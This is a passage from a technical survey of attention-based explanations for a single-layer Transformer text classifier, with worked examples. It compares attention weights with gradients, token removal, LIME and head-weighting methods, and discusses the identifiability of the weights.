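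But a few texts can mislead about a single-layer head too. Its query can match groups of words that have nothing else in common, such as negative adjectives and actors' names, and a small sample of reviews may contain only one of the groups. Words also compete for attention in the softmax. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could implement a rule like "attend to A if present, otherwise B" by giving A the higher match, though they have not studied how often this happens. If "masterpiece" had a scaled match of 5 and "good" one of 3, "masterpiece" would get about 7.4 times the weight of "good" wherever both occurred. In reviews without "masterpiece", the same head would appear to be one that attends to "good".

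The remedy is much simpler for a one-layer classifier than for Claude Haiku 3.5. The classifier's look-up table of matches and value scores covers every word in the vocabulary and needs no sample texts, so reading it is equivalent to trying every year in the fixed prompt.

### Selecting and weighting heads

Many researchers have instead tried to improve the merged map by choosing the most useful head or giving some heads more influence. Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei (2021) tried selecting one head in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers*. They trained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, to classify whole sentences and tested whether its attention could locate the words responsible, such as grammatical errors or expressions of uncertainty. For each head, they scored a token by the average attention weight it received from all positions. They then picked the head whose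 scores best matched human annotations of individual words on a development set, so the method needs labels for words as well as sentences.

The chosen head ranked words fairly well. On essays by learners of English, its mean average precision, which measures how consistently the annotated words rank above the others, was 48.0, compared with 37.9 for LIME and 34.0 for random scores. Deciding which words to highlight was harder. With a cut-off tuned on the same development set, the head's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 24.3 on the essays, compared with 23.2 for random scores. On the uncertainty task, the head and LIME had similar mean average precision (79.8 and 78.4), but LIME's F1 score was much higher (57.1 against 25.6). These figures measure agreement with human annotators, so they show how plausible the explanations are, not how faithful they are to the model.

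The same reservation applies to *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026), which trains a small network to combine the heads. For each token, the network receives the weights between that token and [CLS], in both directions, from the 12 heads in BERT's last layer, and predicts whether a person would mark the token as important. Mihaila trained it on two tasks at a time and tested it on a third. On sentences from film reviews, it reached an F1 score of 0.398, against 0.327 for averaging the heads and 0.258 for random marking. With only the weights from the [CLS] query, the kind that the single-layer classifier has, it scored 0.397. Some of the comparisons are less informative than they look, because random marking scored 0.387 on a grammaticality task, higher than averaged attention and all of the other existing methods in the study.

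Labels are unnecessary if one selects a map by its effect on the model. Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, call their version of this Optimus. For the heads, it considers the average, the product and each head on its own. It combines these with similar choices for the layers and four ways of reading token scores off the final matrix, which makes 784 candidate maps for BERT-base. To score a map, Optimus replaces each token in turn with [UNK], a marker for an unknown word. When all the weights are positive, the score is

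(1/S) Σ_t (drop in the predicted probability when [UNK] replaces token t) / (rank of t in the map)

where S is the number of tokens. A map does well if replacing its top-ranked tokens causes the largest drops. Optimus keeps the best map for each text.

The search raised this score from 0.132 for plain averaging to 0.242 on film reviews classified by BERT. Some improvement was expected because the search selects maps by the same score. The gain was much smaller when measured against words that human annotators had marked, where the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.176 to 0.188. Across the five datasets with human annotations, a single combination chosen in advance did better on average for BERT than a new search for every text. The search was also slow, taking about 132 seconds per film review, compared with 0.009 seconds for plain averaging.

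Mylonas and colleagues also recorded which of 14 options, including the average of the heads, their product and each individual head, agreed best with the annotators on each text. The average came first for 27% of texts, the product for 1%, and most of the individual heads for 5% to 7% each. If the best option were random, the average would come first about 7% of the time. The average is therefore a sensible default, even though another option was better for most texts.

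Another of their experiments, relevant to the missing sign, replaced the weights with the matches from before the softmax, which can be negative. With plain averaging, this version came last in all ten comparisons on BERT, and many of its maps were entirely negative. The approach is unpromising because the softmax produces the same weights when the same number is added to every match, so whether a match is above or below zero has no effect on the output.

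Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, used the effects of removing tokens to learn one fixed coefficient per head. They took 2,000 examples, removed random sets of tokens from each 32 times, and fitted the coefficients so that the weighted attention predicted the change in the model's output. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but explaining a further text then takes less time than a single run. On three language models, the learned coefficients predicted the effects of removal better than the plain average. For one, Phi-3.5-mini, the average was quite inaccurate, while the learned version was nearly as accurate as methods that repeat the removals for every new text. This is more direct evidence of faithfulness than agreement with annotators, although it comes from deep models that generate text.

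*GMAR* (2025) computes the gradient of the predicted class's score at the attention layers and sets each head's coefficient according to the gradient's size, which requires neither labels nor removals. It then combines the layers by attention rollout, which multiplies their attention matrices together. The test used an image classifier, whose tokens are image patches. When the input contained only the highlighted parts of an image, the model's confidence fell by 25.8% with ordinary rollout and by 22.1% with the better version of GMAR. GMAR also beat ordinary rollout on the other three measures, though on one by only 12.16 to 11.97. Grad-CAM, an established gradient method that does not use attention weights, beat GMAR on two of the four measures.

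No set of coefficients for the heads would give an adequate explanation of the four-word review. "Questionable" has 60% of the weight of "popular" in both heads (0.30 against 0.50, and 0.15 against 0.25), so it gets 60% of the score of "popular" in any weighted sum of the two, even if one coefficient is negative. Gradient weighting gives almost the same map as averaging the heads. If we treat the attention weights as free to vary, the gradient of f with respect to α_t^(i) is s_t^(i)/K. Its absolute values add up to 1.6 in head 1 and 1.7 in head 2, so the heads get coefficients of 0.485 and 0.515.

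To rank "questionable" first, the coefficient must vary between tokens as well as heads. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes Grad-SAM, a method by Barkan and colleagues that sets negative gradients to zero and then multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. In the example, the output for the negative class is −f. Applying Grad-SAM to this output and summing over the heads gives "questionable" 0.45 and every other word zero. This ranks the right word first but leaves out "popular" and "menu", which contributed to the positive class. Keeping the negative gradients would restore both words, and each word's sum would then be its contribution to f with the sign reversed.

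## Attention weights compared with gradients, token removal and LIME

Grad-SAM computes its gradient as if the attention weights could change while the text stayed the same, but in the classifier they change only when the text does. Changing one word alters its value vector and the attention weights of all the words. Post-hoc explanations measure the combined effect of these changes. Lopardo and colleagues derived formulas for two such explanations, gradients and LIME, in the single-layer model. The formulas make it possible to separate the contribution of the attention weights from that of the rest of the model.

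### What a gradient measures

A word cannot change by a small amount, but its embedding can, and the gradient is the rate at which the output then changes. Two vectors per head from the earlier analysis are enough to write the result: r, which turns an embedding into a value score, and u, which turns it into a match with the [CLS] query. In this notation, the gradient theorem of Lopardo and colleagues is

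gradient of f with respect to e_t = (1/K) Σ_i α_t^(i) [ r^(i) + (s_t^(i) − f_i) u^(i) ]

The first term is the effect of changing the token's value vector while the attention weights stay fixed. The second is the effect of changing the token's match. A higher match gives the token more weight and the other tokens less, so the head's output moves from its current value, f_i, towards the token's value score, s_t. If s_t equals f_i, shifting weight to the token has no effect. The formula applies to the words of the text but not to [CLS], whose gradient has a further term because its embedding also determines the query.

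In the trained model this gradient has 128 components, but a heat map shows only one number per token. Lopardo and colleagues examine four common ways to get that number: the mean of the components, the sum of their absolute values (the L1 norm), the gradient's Euclidean length (the L2 norm), and its dot product with the embedding (gradient times input).

The two norms have no sign. With a single head, they equal α_t times the norm of r + (s_t − f)u, so they follow the attention weight partly by construction. When a token's value score s_t equals the head's output f, each norm reduces to α_t times the norm of r, a constant multiple of the attention weight. The mean has a sign, but for such a token it is the sign of the mean of r, which has no fixed relation to the direction in which the word pushes the output.

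Gradient times input is more informative. The dot product of r with e_t is the value score and that of u with e_t is the match, so for one head the result is

α_t [ s_t + (s_t − f_i) · (q·k_t / √d_att) ]

This is the token's contribution, α_t s_t, plus a term for shifting attention. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, explain that a plain gradient measures sensitivity, or how much a change in the input would change the output, while gradient times input measures saliency, or the effect of the actual input on the output.

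The second term has a weakness, because it multiplies by the match itself. Lowering every match by 2 leaves the softmax weights, and so the output, unchanged for every text. Gradient times input can still become very different. In head 1 of the four-word review, the weights of 0.10, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10 are consistent with matches of 0, 1.61, 1.10 and 0, or with the same four numbers minus 2:

| Token | Contribution in head 1 | Gradient × input, first set of matches | Gradient × input, all matches lower by 2 |
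|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | −0.08 |
| popular | +0.10 | +0.58 | −0.02 |
| questionable | −0.60 | −1.13 | −0.17 |
| menu | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.18 |

In the last column, "menu" has the largest score and the wrong sign. Sarpong and Commey list "implementation invariance" among the properties one might want from an explanation, meaning that two models that compute the same function should get the same scores. Gradient times input lacks this property if the classifier is treated as a function of the text, because the scores also depend on how the embeddings represent the text.

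### Removing a token

A more direct test is to take the token out and run the model again. In one head, the terms of the other tokens add up to f_i − α_t s_t and their weights to 1 − α_t. The softmax scales these weights back up to a total of 1, so the new output is (f_i − α_t s_t)/(1 − α_t). Subtracting it from the old output gives the effect of the token's presence:

removal effect in head i = α_t (s_t − f_i) / (1 − α_t)

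The effect on f is the mean over the heads. For the example:

| Token | Contribution | Removal effect, head 1 | Removal effect, head 2 | Removal effect on f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | +0.044 | +0.183 | +0.114 |
| popular | +0.10 | +0.600 | +0.183 | +0.392 |
| questionable | −0.45 | −0.686 | −0.326 | −0.506 |
| menu | +0.075 | +0.156 | +0.061 | +0.108 |

Removing "the" lowers the output from −0.275 to −0.389, although the word itself contributes nothing, because its weight of 0.55 in head 2 leaves less weight for the other words. Without it, the weight of "questionable" in that head rises from 0.15 to 0.33, and the head's output falls from −0.15 to −0.33. Measured by token removal, "the" matters slightly more than "menu". Removing "questionable" raises the output to +0.231, so the classifier would label the review positive.

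The four effects add up to +0.108, which is not the output, so they don't divide the prediction among the words. The effects within a head also can't all have the same sign, because the attention-weighted average of s_t − f_i is always zero. Unless all the scores are equal, some tokens score above the head's output and others below it. Suppose the input to a one-head model contains only "good" and "excellent", with equal weights and value scores of 1 and 3. The output is 2. "Good" contributes +0.5, but removing it shifts its weight to "excellent" and raises the output to 3, so its removal effect is −1.

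The formula assumes that the other words stay where they are. Deleting a word from this classifier's input would also move every later word one place to the left, changing its position vector, and add a padding token at the end.

### How LIME samples and fits

LIME removes many words at once. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes its standard implementation. For a text with d distinct words, LIME picks a number s uniformly at random from 1 to d, then picks s of the words at random. It removes every occurrence of those words, or replaces them with [UNK] in the version that Lopardo and colleagues analyse. It repeats this 5,000 times by default and records the model's output for each altered text. A list z of ones and zeros marks which words remain in each text.

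Each altered text then gets a weight in the fit, which shrinks as more words go missing:

π = exp( −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²) )

The bandwidth ν controls how fast it shrinks. With the default of 0.25, a text that has lost 10% of its words has a weight of 0.98, one that has lost half has 0.50, and one that has lost 90% has 0.02. Finally, LIME fits a linear model to the outputs by minimising

Σ π (y − β·z)² + λ‖β‖²

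where y is the model's output for an altered text. The coefficient β_j is the explanation for word j. The penalty λ is 1 by default and has little effect beside thousands of samples.

Removing a single token compares the review with a copy that lacks only that token, whereas LIME compares texts that on average lack about half of the words. A LIME coefficient is therefore a kind of average effect of a word's presence across many incomplete versions of the review. The coefficient also depends on the bandwidth. In one example from Mardaoui and Garreau, the coefficient of "came" is negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

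LIME explains simple models as one would hope. Mardaoui and Garreau show that if a model outputs 1 when a particular word is present and 0 otherwise, LIME gives that word a coefficient of 1 and all others 0. They also prove that the coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of samples grows. Their proof requires a number of samples that increases with d⁹ and exp(10/ν²), and the latter is e^160 at the default bandwidth. But their predictions closely match LIME's results with 5,000 samples, so the bound is probably far higher than necessary.

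### The LIME theorem

With a very large bandwidth, all the altered texts count equally, and for long texts the coefficient approaches

β_j = 3 E[f(X) | word j kept] − (3/d) Σ_k E[f(X) | word k kept]

where X is a randomly altered text. The formula compares the average output when word j survives with the average output when a typical word survives. Lopardo and colleagues computed these averages for the attention classifier. If word j stands at position t, their result is

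β_j ≈ (3/2K) Σ_i ( α_t^(i) s_t^(i) − α_h,t^(i) s_h,t^(i) )

The subscript h stands for [UNK], so s_h,t is the value score of [UNK] at position t, and α_h,t is the attention weight it would receive there if every token in the window were [UNK]. Apart from the factor of 3/2, the LIME coefficient is the word's contribution minus the contribution of the [UNK] replacing it. The attention weight appears only multiplied by the value score, as in the first term of gradient times input. Lopardo and colleagues count this as an advantage of LIME over the plain weights.

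The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- All the tokens in the text are distinct.
- The text has T = T_max^ε tokens, with ε between 0 and 1, so it fills a shrinking fraction of the window as the window grows.
- The value vectors stay bounded, and the exponentials of the matches stay between two positive constants.

Under the last condition, each attention weight is of the order of 1/T_max, which excludes a head that keeps giving one token a fixed share of its weight, such as half, as the window grows. Under the second condition, padding fills most of the window, so replacing a few words hardly changes the softmax denominator.

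Lopardo and colleagues checked the formula against the official LIME software on their whole test set of film reviews, including reviews with repeated words. The Euclidean distance between the predicted and actual coefficients averaged 0.808, with a standard deviation of 0.219. That distance covers all the words in a review. For a review with 71 distinct words, like the one they plot, the average distance amounts to about 0.1 per word, while the largest coefficients in a similar plot in their slides are around 1 in size.

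The theoretical guarantee is weaker than this match suggests. The paper gives the size of the error as T_max to the power of 2 − ε or 3/2, whichever is larger. Such an error would grow with the window and make the result useless. The proof in the appendix has negative exponents, ε − 2 and −3/2, so the signs in the theorem are evidently a misprint. Even with the signs corrected, the bounds apply to one position at a time. With 256 positions and all constants ignored, an error of 256^(−3/2) is about 0.0002, well below a typical weight of 0.004, but the errors across all positions could add up to 0.06.

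Two simple cases show that the formula itself also needs correcting. In the first, every token, including [UNK], has a value score of 1. The output is then 1 for every text, so every coefficient should be zero, but the formula gives 1.5 times the difference between α_t and α_h,t. It omits the weight that a word takes from the other positions. The change at each position is tiny, but summed over T_max positions, these changes are as large as the main term.

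The second case concerns the factor of 3/2. For a model that outputs 1 when word j is present and 0 otherwise, the limit formula gives the correct coefficient, 3 × 1 − 3 × 2/3 = 1. The 2/3 is the chance that word j survives when some other word is known to have survived. It is above 1/2 because texts with a surviving word tend to have lost fewer words. The appendix averages as if all numbers of deletions were equally likely even after a word is known to have survived, so it gets 1/2 instead of 2/3 and a coefficient of 3/2 instead of 1.

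With both corrections, a first-order calculation for a window that is mostly padding gives

β_j ≈ (1/K) Σ_i [ α_t^(i) (s_t^(i) − f_i) − α_h,t^(i) (s_h,t^(i) − f_i) ]

This is also approximately the effect of replacing that one word with [UNK]. The constant factor doesn't affect the ranking of the words, but subtracting f_i can change it. The proof does not explain the close match with LIME on real reviews, which was found experimentally with the default bandwidth and texts that can fill much or all of the window. Lopardo and colleagues' broader conclusion still holds. LIME's coefficients depend on the value scores and the final layer, so the attention weights alone do not determine them.

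### Fitting a sum to an average

LIME's linear model assumes that each word adds a fixed amount to the output. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single-layer Transformer cannot work this way, apart from trivial cases. In a text made up of one repeated word, an additive model's output would change by the same amount with every repetition, but an attention head averages identical value vectors, so its output stays the same. If "questionable" has a value score of −2 in a head, the head gives −2 whether the word appears once or ten times.

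The proof leaves out position vectors and assumes there are no padding tokens to take some of the attention weight. Leemann and colleagues therefore also tested ordinary models that use positions. They generated texts of about 15 words from a vocabulary of 10, labelled them by an additive rule, and trained BERT, GPT-2 and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on them. When the input repeated the word "perfect", these models' outputs stayed almost constant as the text grew longer. Simple networks without attention learned the rule well.

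The two results are consistent. The classifier of Lopardo and colleagues is close to additive on a short review in a large window, because the padding absorbs the changes in weight. A review that fills the window has no padding, so the linear model has to average over effects that depend on which other words are present.

Leemann and colleagues propose replacing the linear model with one that gives each word two numbers, a value and an importance. It averages the values, weighted by the softmax of the importances, to compute the output. This is the same calculation as one head of the single-layer classifier without its position vectors, where the value is the value score and the importance is the match in the look-up table described earlier. On texts with up to ten words removed, its error in predicting the output of the model being explained was up to 70% lower than that of the closest competing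 method.

On film reviews, the values had an average rank correlation of 0.64 with the word weights of a simple word-counting classifier, while the importances had a correlation of only 0.34. In one review, "the" had a positive value but a very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it.

Leemann and colleagues also describe fading a word out gradually by multiplying its softmax term by a number that falls from 1 to 0. They give the initial rate of change as proportional to the word's value times the exponential of its importance, which would rank words by contribution. Differentiating their formula directly gives α_t(s_t − f), which is the removal effect without its denominator. With this expression, "the" scores +0.061 in the four-word review rather than zero.

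### The case for post-hoc methods

Bastings and Filippova argue that most of the debate over attention leaves its goal and intended user unstated. The goal is to find which input words mattered most for a prediction, and the user is a developer who needs a faithful account of the model. Saliency methods address that goal directly, and most of them follow the whole computation from the input embeddings to the output, whereas an attention weight reflects a single point in it. Critics often test attention by comparing it with gradients, and Bastings and Filippova ask why one wouldn't simply use the gradients.

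They think convenience is a poor reason to use attention as an explanation. A gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass, and removing each of n words in turn takes n + 1 forward passes. They leave LIME out of their comparison because it needs more computation. They still think attention's role is worth studying, and accept that attention could be a useful explanation for other users and purposes.

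One part of this argument, that the vectors receiving attention may already contain information from other words, applies less to a single-layer classifier because such mixing requires an earlier layer. The main point stands, but in this model the contributions supply what the weights leave out, without any post-hoc method.

Lopardo and colleagues also favor post-hoc methods, concluding in their paper that these capture more useful insights than attention weights alone. The 2025 slides two of them co-wrote with Garreau are more cautious and end with "no clear recommended choice".

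That caution is reasonable because the methods measure different things. A contribution is what a word's value vector adds under the attention weights computed for that text. A gradient describes the effect of a slight change to the word's embedding, and the changed embedding usually matches no actual word. A removal effect is the change in the output when the word is deleted from the review, while a LIME coefficient averages over versions of the review with many words missing. The removal effect therefore shows whether deleting "questionable" would reverse the verdict, but only the contributions can be used to divide −0.275 among the four words.

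### The choice of replacement

Removal sounds like a single operation, but methods carry it out in several ways, and the result depends on what takes the word's place. Suppose the replacement has a value score of s_h and a share a of the original softmax total. Its effect in one head is then

[ α_t (s_t − f_i) − a (s_h − f_i) ] / (1 − α_t + a)

When a = 0, the formula gives the removal effect described earlier. If the replacement has the same match as the original word, a equals α_t and the formula reduces to α_t (s_t − s_h). If the replacement's value score s_h is also zero, the result is exactly the contribution, α_t s_t. If both conditions held for every replacement, the softmax total would never change, the output would be linear in the presence of the words, and LIME would return the contributions too.

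Real replacement tokens have no reason to be so neutral. Suppose that [UNK] had the same match as each word it replaced but a value score of −1 in both heads:

| Token | Contribution | Effect of replacing with [UNK] at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | +0.325 |
| popular | +0.10 | +0.475 |
| questionable | −0.45 | −0.225 |
| menu | +0.075 | +0.15 |

"Popular" now has the largest effect and "the" the second largest, because replacing either word makes the review more negative. Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for choosing the replacement's embedding carefully. In their model, [UNK] has the same embedding as the padding, so a padding score far from zero also distorts LIME's coefficients.

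Bastings and Filippova describe removal as setting a word's embedding to zero, but that doesn't delete the word from this classifier either. A zero embedding has a match of zero, and since exp(0) = 1, it still receives a share of the weight. Bastings and Filippova mention all zeros or a row of [MASK] tokens as baselines for integrated gradients. They also concede that a damaged text may be unlike anything in the training data. The output can then drop because the input is strange rather than because an important word is missing, which also complicates the erasure experiments used to test explanations.

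When a word is repeated, LIME by default removes every occurrence together, although a model with position vectors can treat them quite differently. Lopardo and colleagues point out that the official software has a setting that treats each occurrence as a separate word.

### What agreement between methods can show

Post-hoc methods should agree with each other if they measure the same quantity. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Order in the Court* with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input) and two methods that approximate Shapley values, a way of dividing credit from game theory. They applied these methods to DistilBERT and a BiLSTM, a recurrent network with one attention layer, using 500 texts from each of five datasets. For DistilBERT, they combined the attention weights across layers by rollout.

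Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The post-hoc methods had an average τ of 0.27 with each other and 0.17 with attention. Without ties, a τ of 0.27 means that two methods put about 63% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

The post-hoc methods agreed with one another much more on the BiLSTM, where the average was 0.43, than on DistilBERT, where it was 0.11. Their average agreement with attention barely changed, at 0.18 on the BiLSTM and 0.17 on DistilBERT, so on DistilBERT they agreed with attention slightly more than with one another. On short film-review sentences, the τ between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.87 with the BiLSTM and 0.05 with DistilBERT.

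Other studies have found a similar lack of agreement. For models that summarise text, *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) reports a rank correlation of 0.64 between attention and DeepLIFT but only 0.1 between attention and LIME. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) measured agreement in six ways. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, explanation methods agreed somewhat more on which features belonged in the top five than on their exact order. According to Sarpong and Commey, the 2022 study covered six methods and four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5.

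These results weaken an argument against using attention weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace reported in 2019 that attention weights correlate only weakly with gradients and removal effects, and took this as evidence that the weights are unfaithful. Neely and colleagues object that the same standard would rule out nearly every method, since at most one of several conflicting rankings could be close to the ideal. They think the standard is more likely to be wrong. A ranking captures only a small part of a model's behaviour, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. Many words in a text also matter little, and if two methods order those words differently, the correlation can fall even when the methods agree about the few words that matter.

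The four-word review supports this objection. Ranked by size, the contributions run "questionable", "popular", "menu", "the", while the removal effects put "the" ahead of "menu". One of the six pairs changes order, so τ between the two rankings is 0.67. Both rankings are exact and describe the same model. The average attention weights have a τ of 0 with the contributions and 0.33 with the removal effects. A critic who relied on correlation would therefore judge attention more harshly against the contributions than against the removal effects.

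High agreement doesn't prove faithfulness either, because methods can agree for reasons unrelated to the model. Neely and colleagues tested one Shapley method that builds on integrated gradients, and the two had a τ of 0.94 on film reviews with the BiLSTM. They left such pairs out of their averages because similar algorithms inflate agreement. The gradient theorem shows that attention has the same problem. In a single head, the norm of the gradient contains α_t as a factor, so some correlation between attention weights and gradient norms is guaranteed and isn't independent confirmation.

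Neely and colleagues recommend comparing rankings only where a true ranking is known, and otherwise testing explanations directly. Sarpong and Commey go further and consider it usually ill-posed to ask which method is correct until one specifies which properties an explanation should have. They cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy even a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The choice of properties is easier to make explicit for the single-layer classifier, because one can compute each word's contribution and the effect of removing it exactly from the model's weights and value scores.

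## Different attention weights with the same prediction

A head's weights and value scores determine its output, but its output and value scores do not determine its weights. In head 1 of the four-word review, one can take all the weight off "popular" and "menu", give most of it to "the", and still get −0.40:

| Token | Value score | Actual weight | Other weight | Actual weight × score | Other weight × score |
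|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| popular | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 | +0.10 | 0 |
| questionable | −2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| menu | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Sum | | 1 | 1 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

The zeros, which a softmax can only approach, aren't essential. Weights of 0.774, 0.010, 0.206 and 0.010 also give −0.40.

Such alternatives usually exist. A head's T weights must sum to 1, and their products with the value scores must add up to the head's output. These two equations in T unknowns generally leave T − 2 free dimensions, which is two for the four-word review and 254 for a window of 256 positions. If only the classifier's final output has to stay the same, a change in one head's output can also offset a change in another's. The two heads of the example then have eight weights and three equations, which leaves five free dimensions instead of four.

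The weights are still constrained because none of them can be negative. "Questionable" is the only word with a negative value score, so the head cannot reach −0.40 without giving it some weight. Solving the two equations for that weight gives 0.2 + 0.1 × (the weight of "popular") + 0.5 × (the weight of "menu"), which always lies between 0.20 and 0.47. But the weight of "the" can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.80.

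*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which two tokens have equal value vectors. Moving attention weight from one token to the other then does not change the output.

### The null space of the value vectors

In a full Transformer, a head passes on a vector, which is harder to reproduce with different weights than a single number. With value vectors of d_v numbers, alternative weights have to satisfy d_v + 1 equations. Brunner and colleagues worked out when such weights still exist. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely.

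Their argument uses a matrix with one row per token, where each row is the token's value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix. Value vectors have d_v dimensions, so at most d_v rows can be linearly independent. If a text has T tokens and T is greater than d_v, some rows are combinations of others, and certain changes to the attention weights leave the head's output unchanged. These changes form the matrix's left null space, which has at least T − d_v dimensions, or at least T − d_v − 1 if the changes must also sum to zero.

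The new weights must not be negative either. Brunner and colleagues deal with this by shrinking the change. If a change would lower the weight α_t by an amount b_t, one can apply it in full or in part up to the factor

λ = the smallest value of α_t / b_t among the weights that fall

Since every softmax weight is positive, λ is greater than zero and an alternative exists. The alternative may differ very little from the original weights if the head puts nearly all its weight on one token.

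Lopardo and colleagues trained a classifier with 256 positions and 64-number value vectors. In this classifier, a head's attention weights can change along at least 191 independent directions without changing its averaged value vector. Changes along up to 63 more directions alter that vector but not the head's contribution to the prediction, because the final layer uses only the vector's component along one direction.

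Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting the part of the weights that lies in the null space and called the remainder effective attention. In BERT, whose heads also have 64-number value vectors, raw and effective attention are identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens. Above that length, the correlation between them falls as the text grows.

Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, compared raw and effective attention in BERT on five language tasks, using an image classifier to sort attention maps by visual pattern. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of maps with vertical stripes, which mostly come from weight on separators, fell from 27.9% with raw attention to 11.5% with effective attention. The share with block patterns, which may reflect the content of the sentences, rose from 4.5% to 32.6%. The separator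 [SEP] no longer dominated on most tasks, but [CLS] kept its weight. This contradicts a single worked example from Brunner and colleagues, in which both faded. It also differs from the vector norms of Kobayashi and colleagues, which were small for [CLS] too.

Effective attention is much less useful in the single-layer classifier. The stacked matrix there has a single column, the value scores. Subtracting everything in its null space leaves

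effective α_t = f_i s_t / Σ_u s_u²

For head 1 this gives 0, −0.016, 0.159 and −0.079. The actual weights enter the formula only through the output f_i, so both sets of weights in the table above have the same effective attention. "Menu" now has a negative weight and a positive score, which suggests that it pushed the review towards the negative class, but its contribution in that head was +0.10. The projection removes any part of the weights that the output does not determine, and in this model that includes nearly all the information about how the head's weight was distributed.

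Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, object that negative weights are hard to interpret. Their variant, efficient attention, uses a projection that keeps the sum of the weights at 1. For head 1 it gives 0.242, 0.234, 0.324 and 0.201. Their proof that these weights can never be negative is wrong, since value scores of 1, −1 and 0 with weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give the second token an efficient attention of −0.15. In their experiments, sets of weights that gave the same prediction had the same efficient attention up to rounding, and swapping one efficient attention for another changed the prediction. If "prediction" means the head's output, the definition of efficient attention guarantees both results for a linear head with fixed value vectors.

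### Weights that a head can produce

A head may be unable to produce alternative weights that give the same output, because it has to compute its weights from queries and keys. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that Brunner and colleagues left this step out. A head's matrix of matches is a product of queries and keys, so its rank cannot exceed the length of a key. An arbitrary alternative attention matrix usually needs a matrix of matches with a higher rank.

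Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this with a single-layer encoder trained on IMDb reviews. They used Brunner and colleagues' method to build 1,000 alternative attention matrices for each of a set of reviews 66 to 128 tokens long. The head could not have produced any of these alternatives, because they all required a matrix of query-key scores with a rank above 64, the maximum the keys allow. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than the earlier proof suggests, though still not unique.

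This restriction comes from the rows of the attention matrix taken together, so it doesn't apply to the single-layer classifier, where only the [CLS] row affects the prediction. A single row of matches has rank at most 1, and keys of any length can produce a row of that rank. The matches depend on the vector u, and training can set its 128 numbers freely. If the embeddings of the four words in the example are linearly independent, some u produces the weights 0.774, 0.010, 0.206 and 0.010.

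But u is the same for every text. Preserving a head's output on one review puts one condition on the 128 numbers in u, and preserving it on all 25,000 test reviews puts 25,000. With the embeddings and value scores fixed, a change to u that leaves one prediction intact will generally alter others.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also suggest making weights more identifiable by shortening the keys, or by lengthening the value vectors from 64 to 512 numbers and adding up the heads' outputs instead of joining them end to end. In a test on IMDb, the second design kept the rows of the value matrix linearly independent for texts of up to about 380 tokens. The limit was below 512, probably because long texts contain related words, whose vectors are more likely to be combinations of one another.

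Neither change reduced accuracy overall on ten text classification datasets. With keys of the usual length, 64, the layer with longer value vectors did better than the regular one on all ten (on IMDb, 0.877 against 0.803), though Bhardwaj and colleagues note that its extra parameters may help. The regular layer improved with shorter keys, reaching 0.884 on IMDb when each key was a single number. However, Bhardwaj and colleagues define identifiability relative to the head's output vector. If a linear layer then reduces that vector to one number, as in the classifier of Lopardo and colleagues, the weights again have T − 2 free dimensions.

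### Jain and Wallace's experiments

The algebra came after experiments by Jain and Wallace (2019). In *Attention is not Explanation*, they argued that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both expectations on classifying sentiment, classifying news topics, identifying diagnoses in hospital records, answering questions and judging inference between sentences.

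Their main model was a BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions and produces a vector, the hidden state, for each position. One attention layer averages these vectors, and a final layer makes the prediction. For comparison, they trained a simpler "average" encoder that processes each word's embedding separately, so no word affects another word's vector.

In the BiLSTM, attention weights agreed only weakly with gradients. Kendall's τ averaged 0.37 on IMDb, and on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. For the average encoder it was about 0.65 on both datasets. The average encoder's weights also agreed much better with the effect of leaving a word out, by about 0.375 on average. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM caused the weak agreement, because its attention depends on hidden states that may reflect the whole text, while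 a heat map assigns the weights to single words.

The average encoder does better partly because of how they computed the gradient. They held the attention weights fixed and took the gradient for each word's own vocabulary entry. In a one-head version of the small classifier without position vectors, this measure is |α_t s_t|, the size of the word's contribution. The average encoder is close to that model, so its τ of 0.65 roughly measures how well the weight alone ranks words by the size of their contribution. If there were no ties, a τ of 0.65 would mean that about 82% of pairs were in the right order.

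The second group of tests changed only the attention weights of a trained model. Jain and Wallace first shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. For many texts the change was small, even when one word had a large weight. They then searched, for each text separately, for "adversarial" weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the predicted probability by no more than 0.01 in classification tasks. They measured the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. The divergence often came close to this maximum. The two sets of weights in the first table have a divergence of 0.37.

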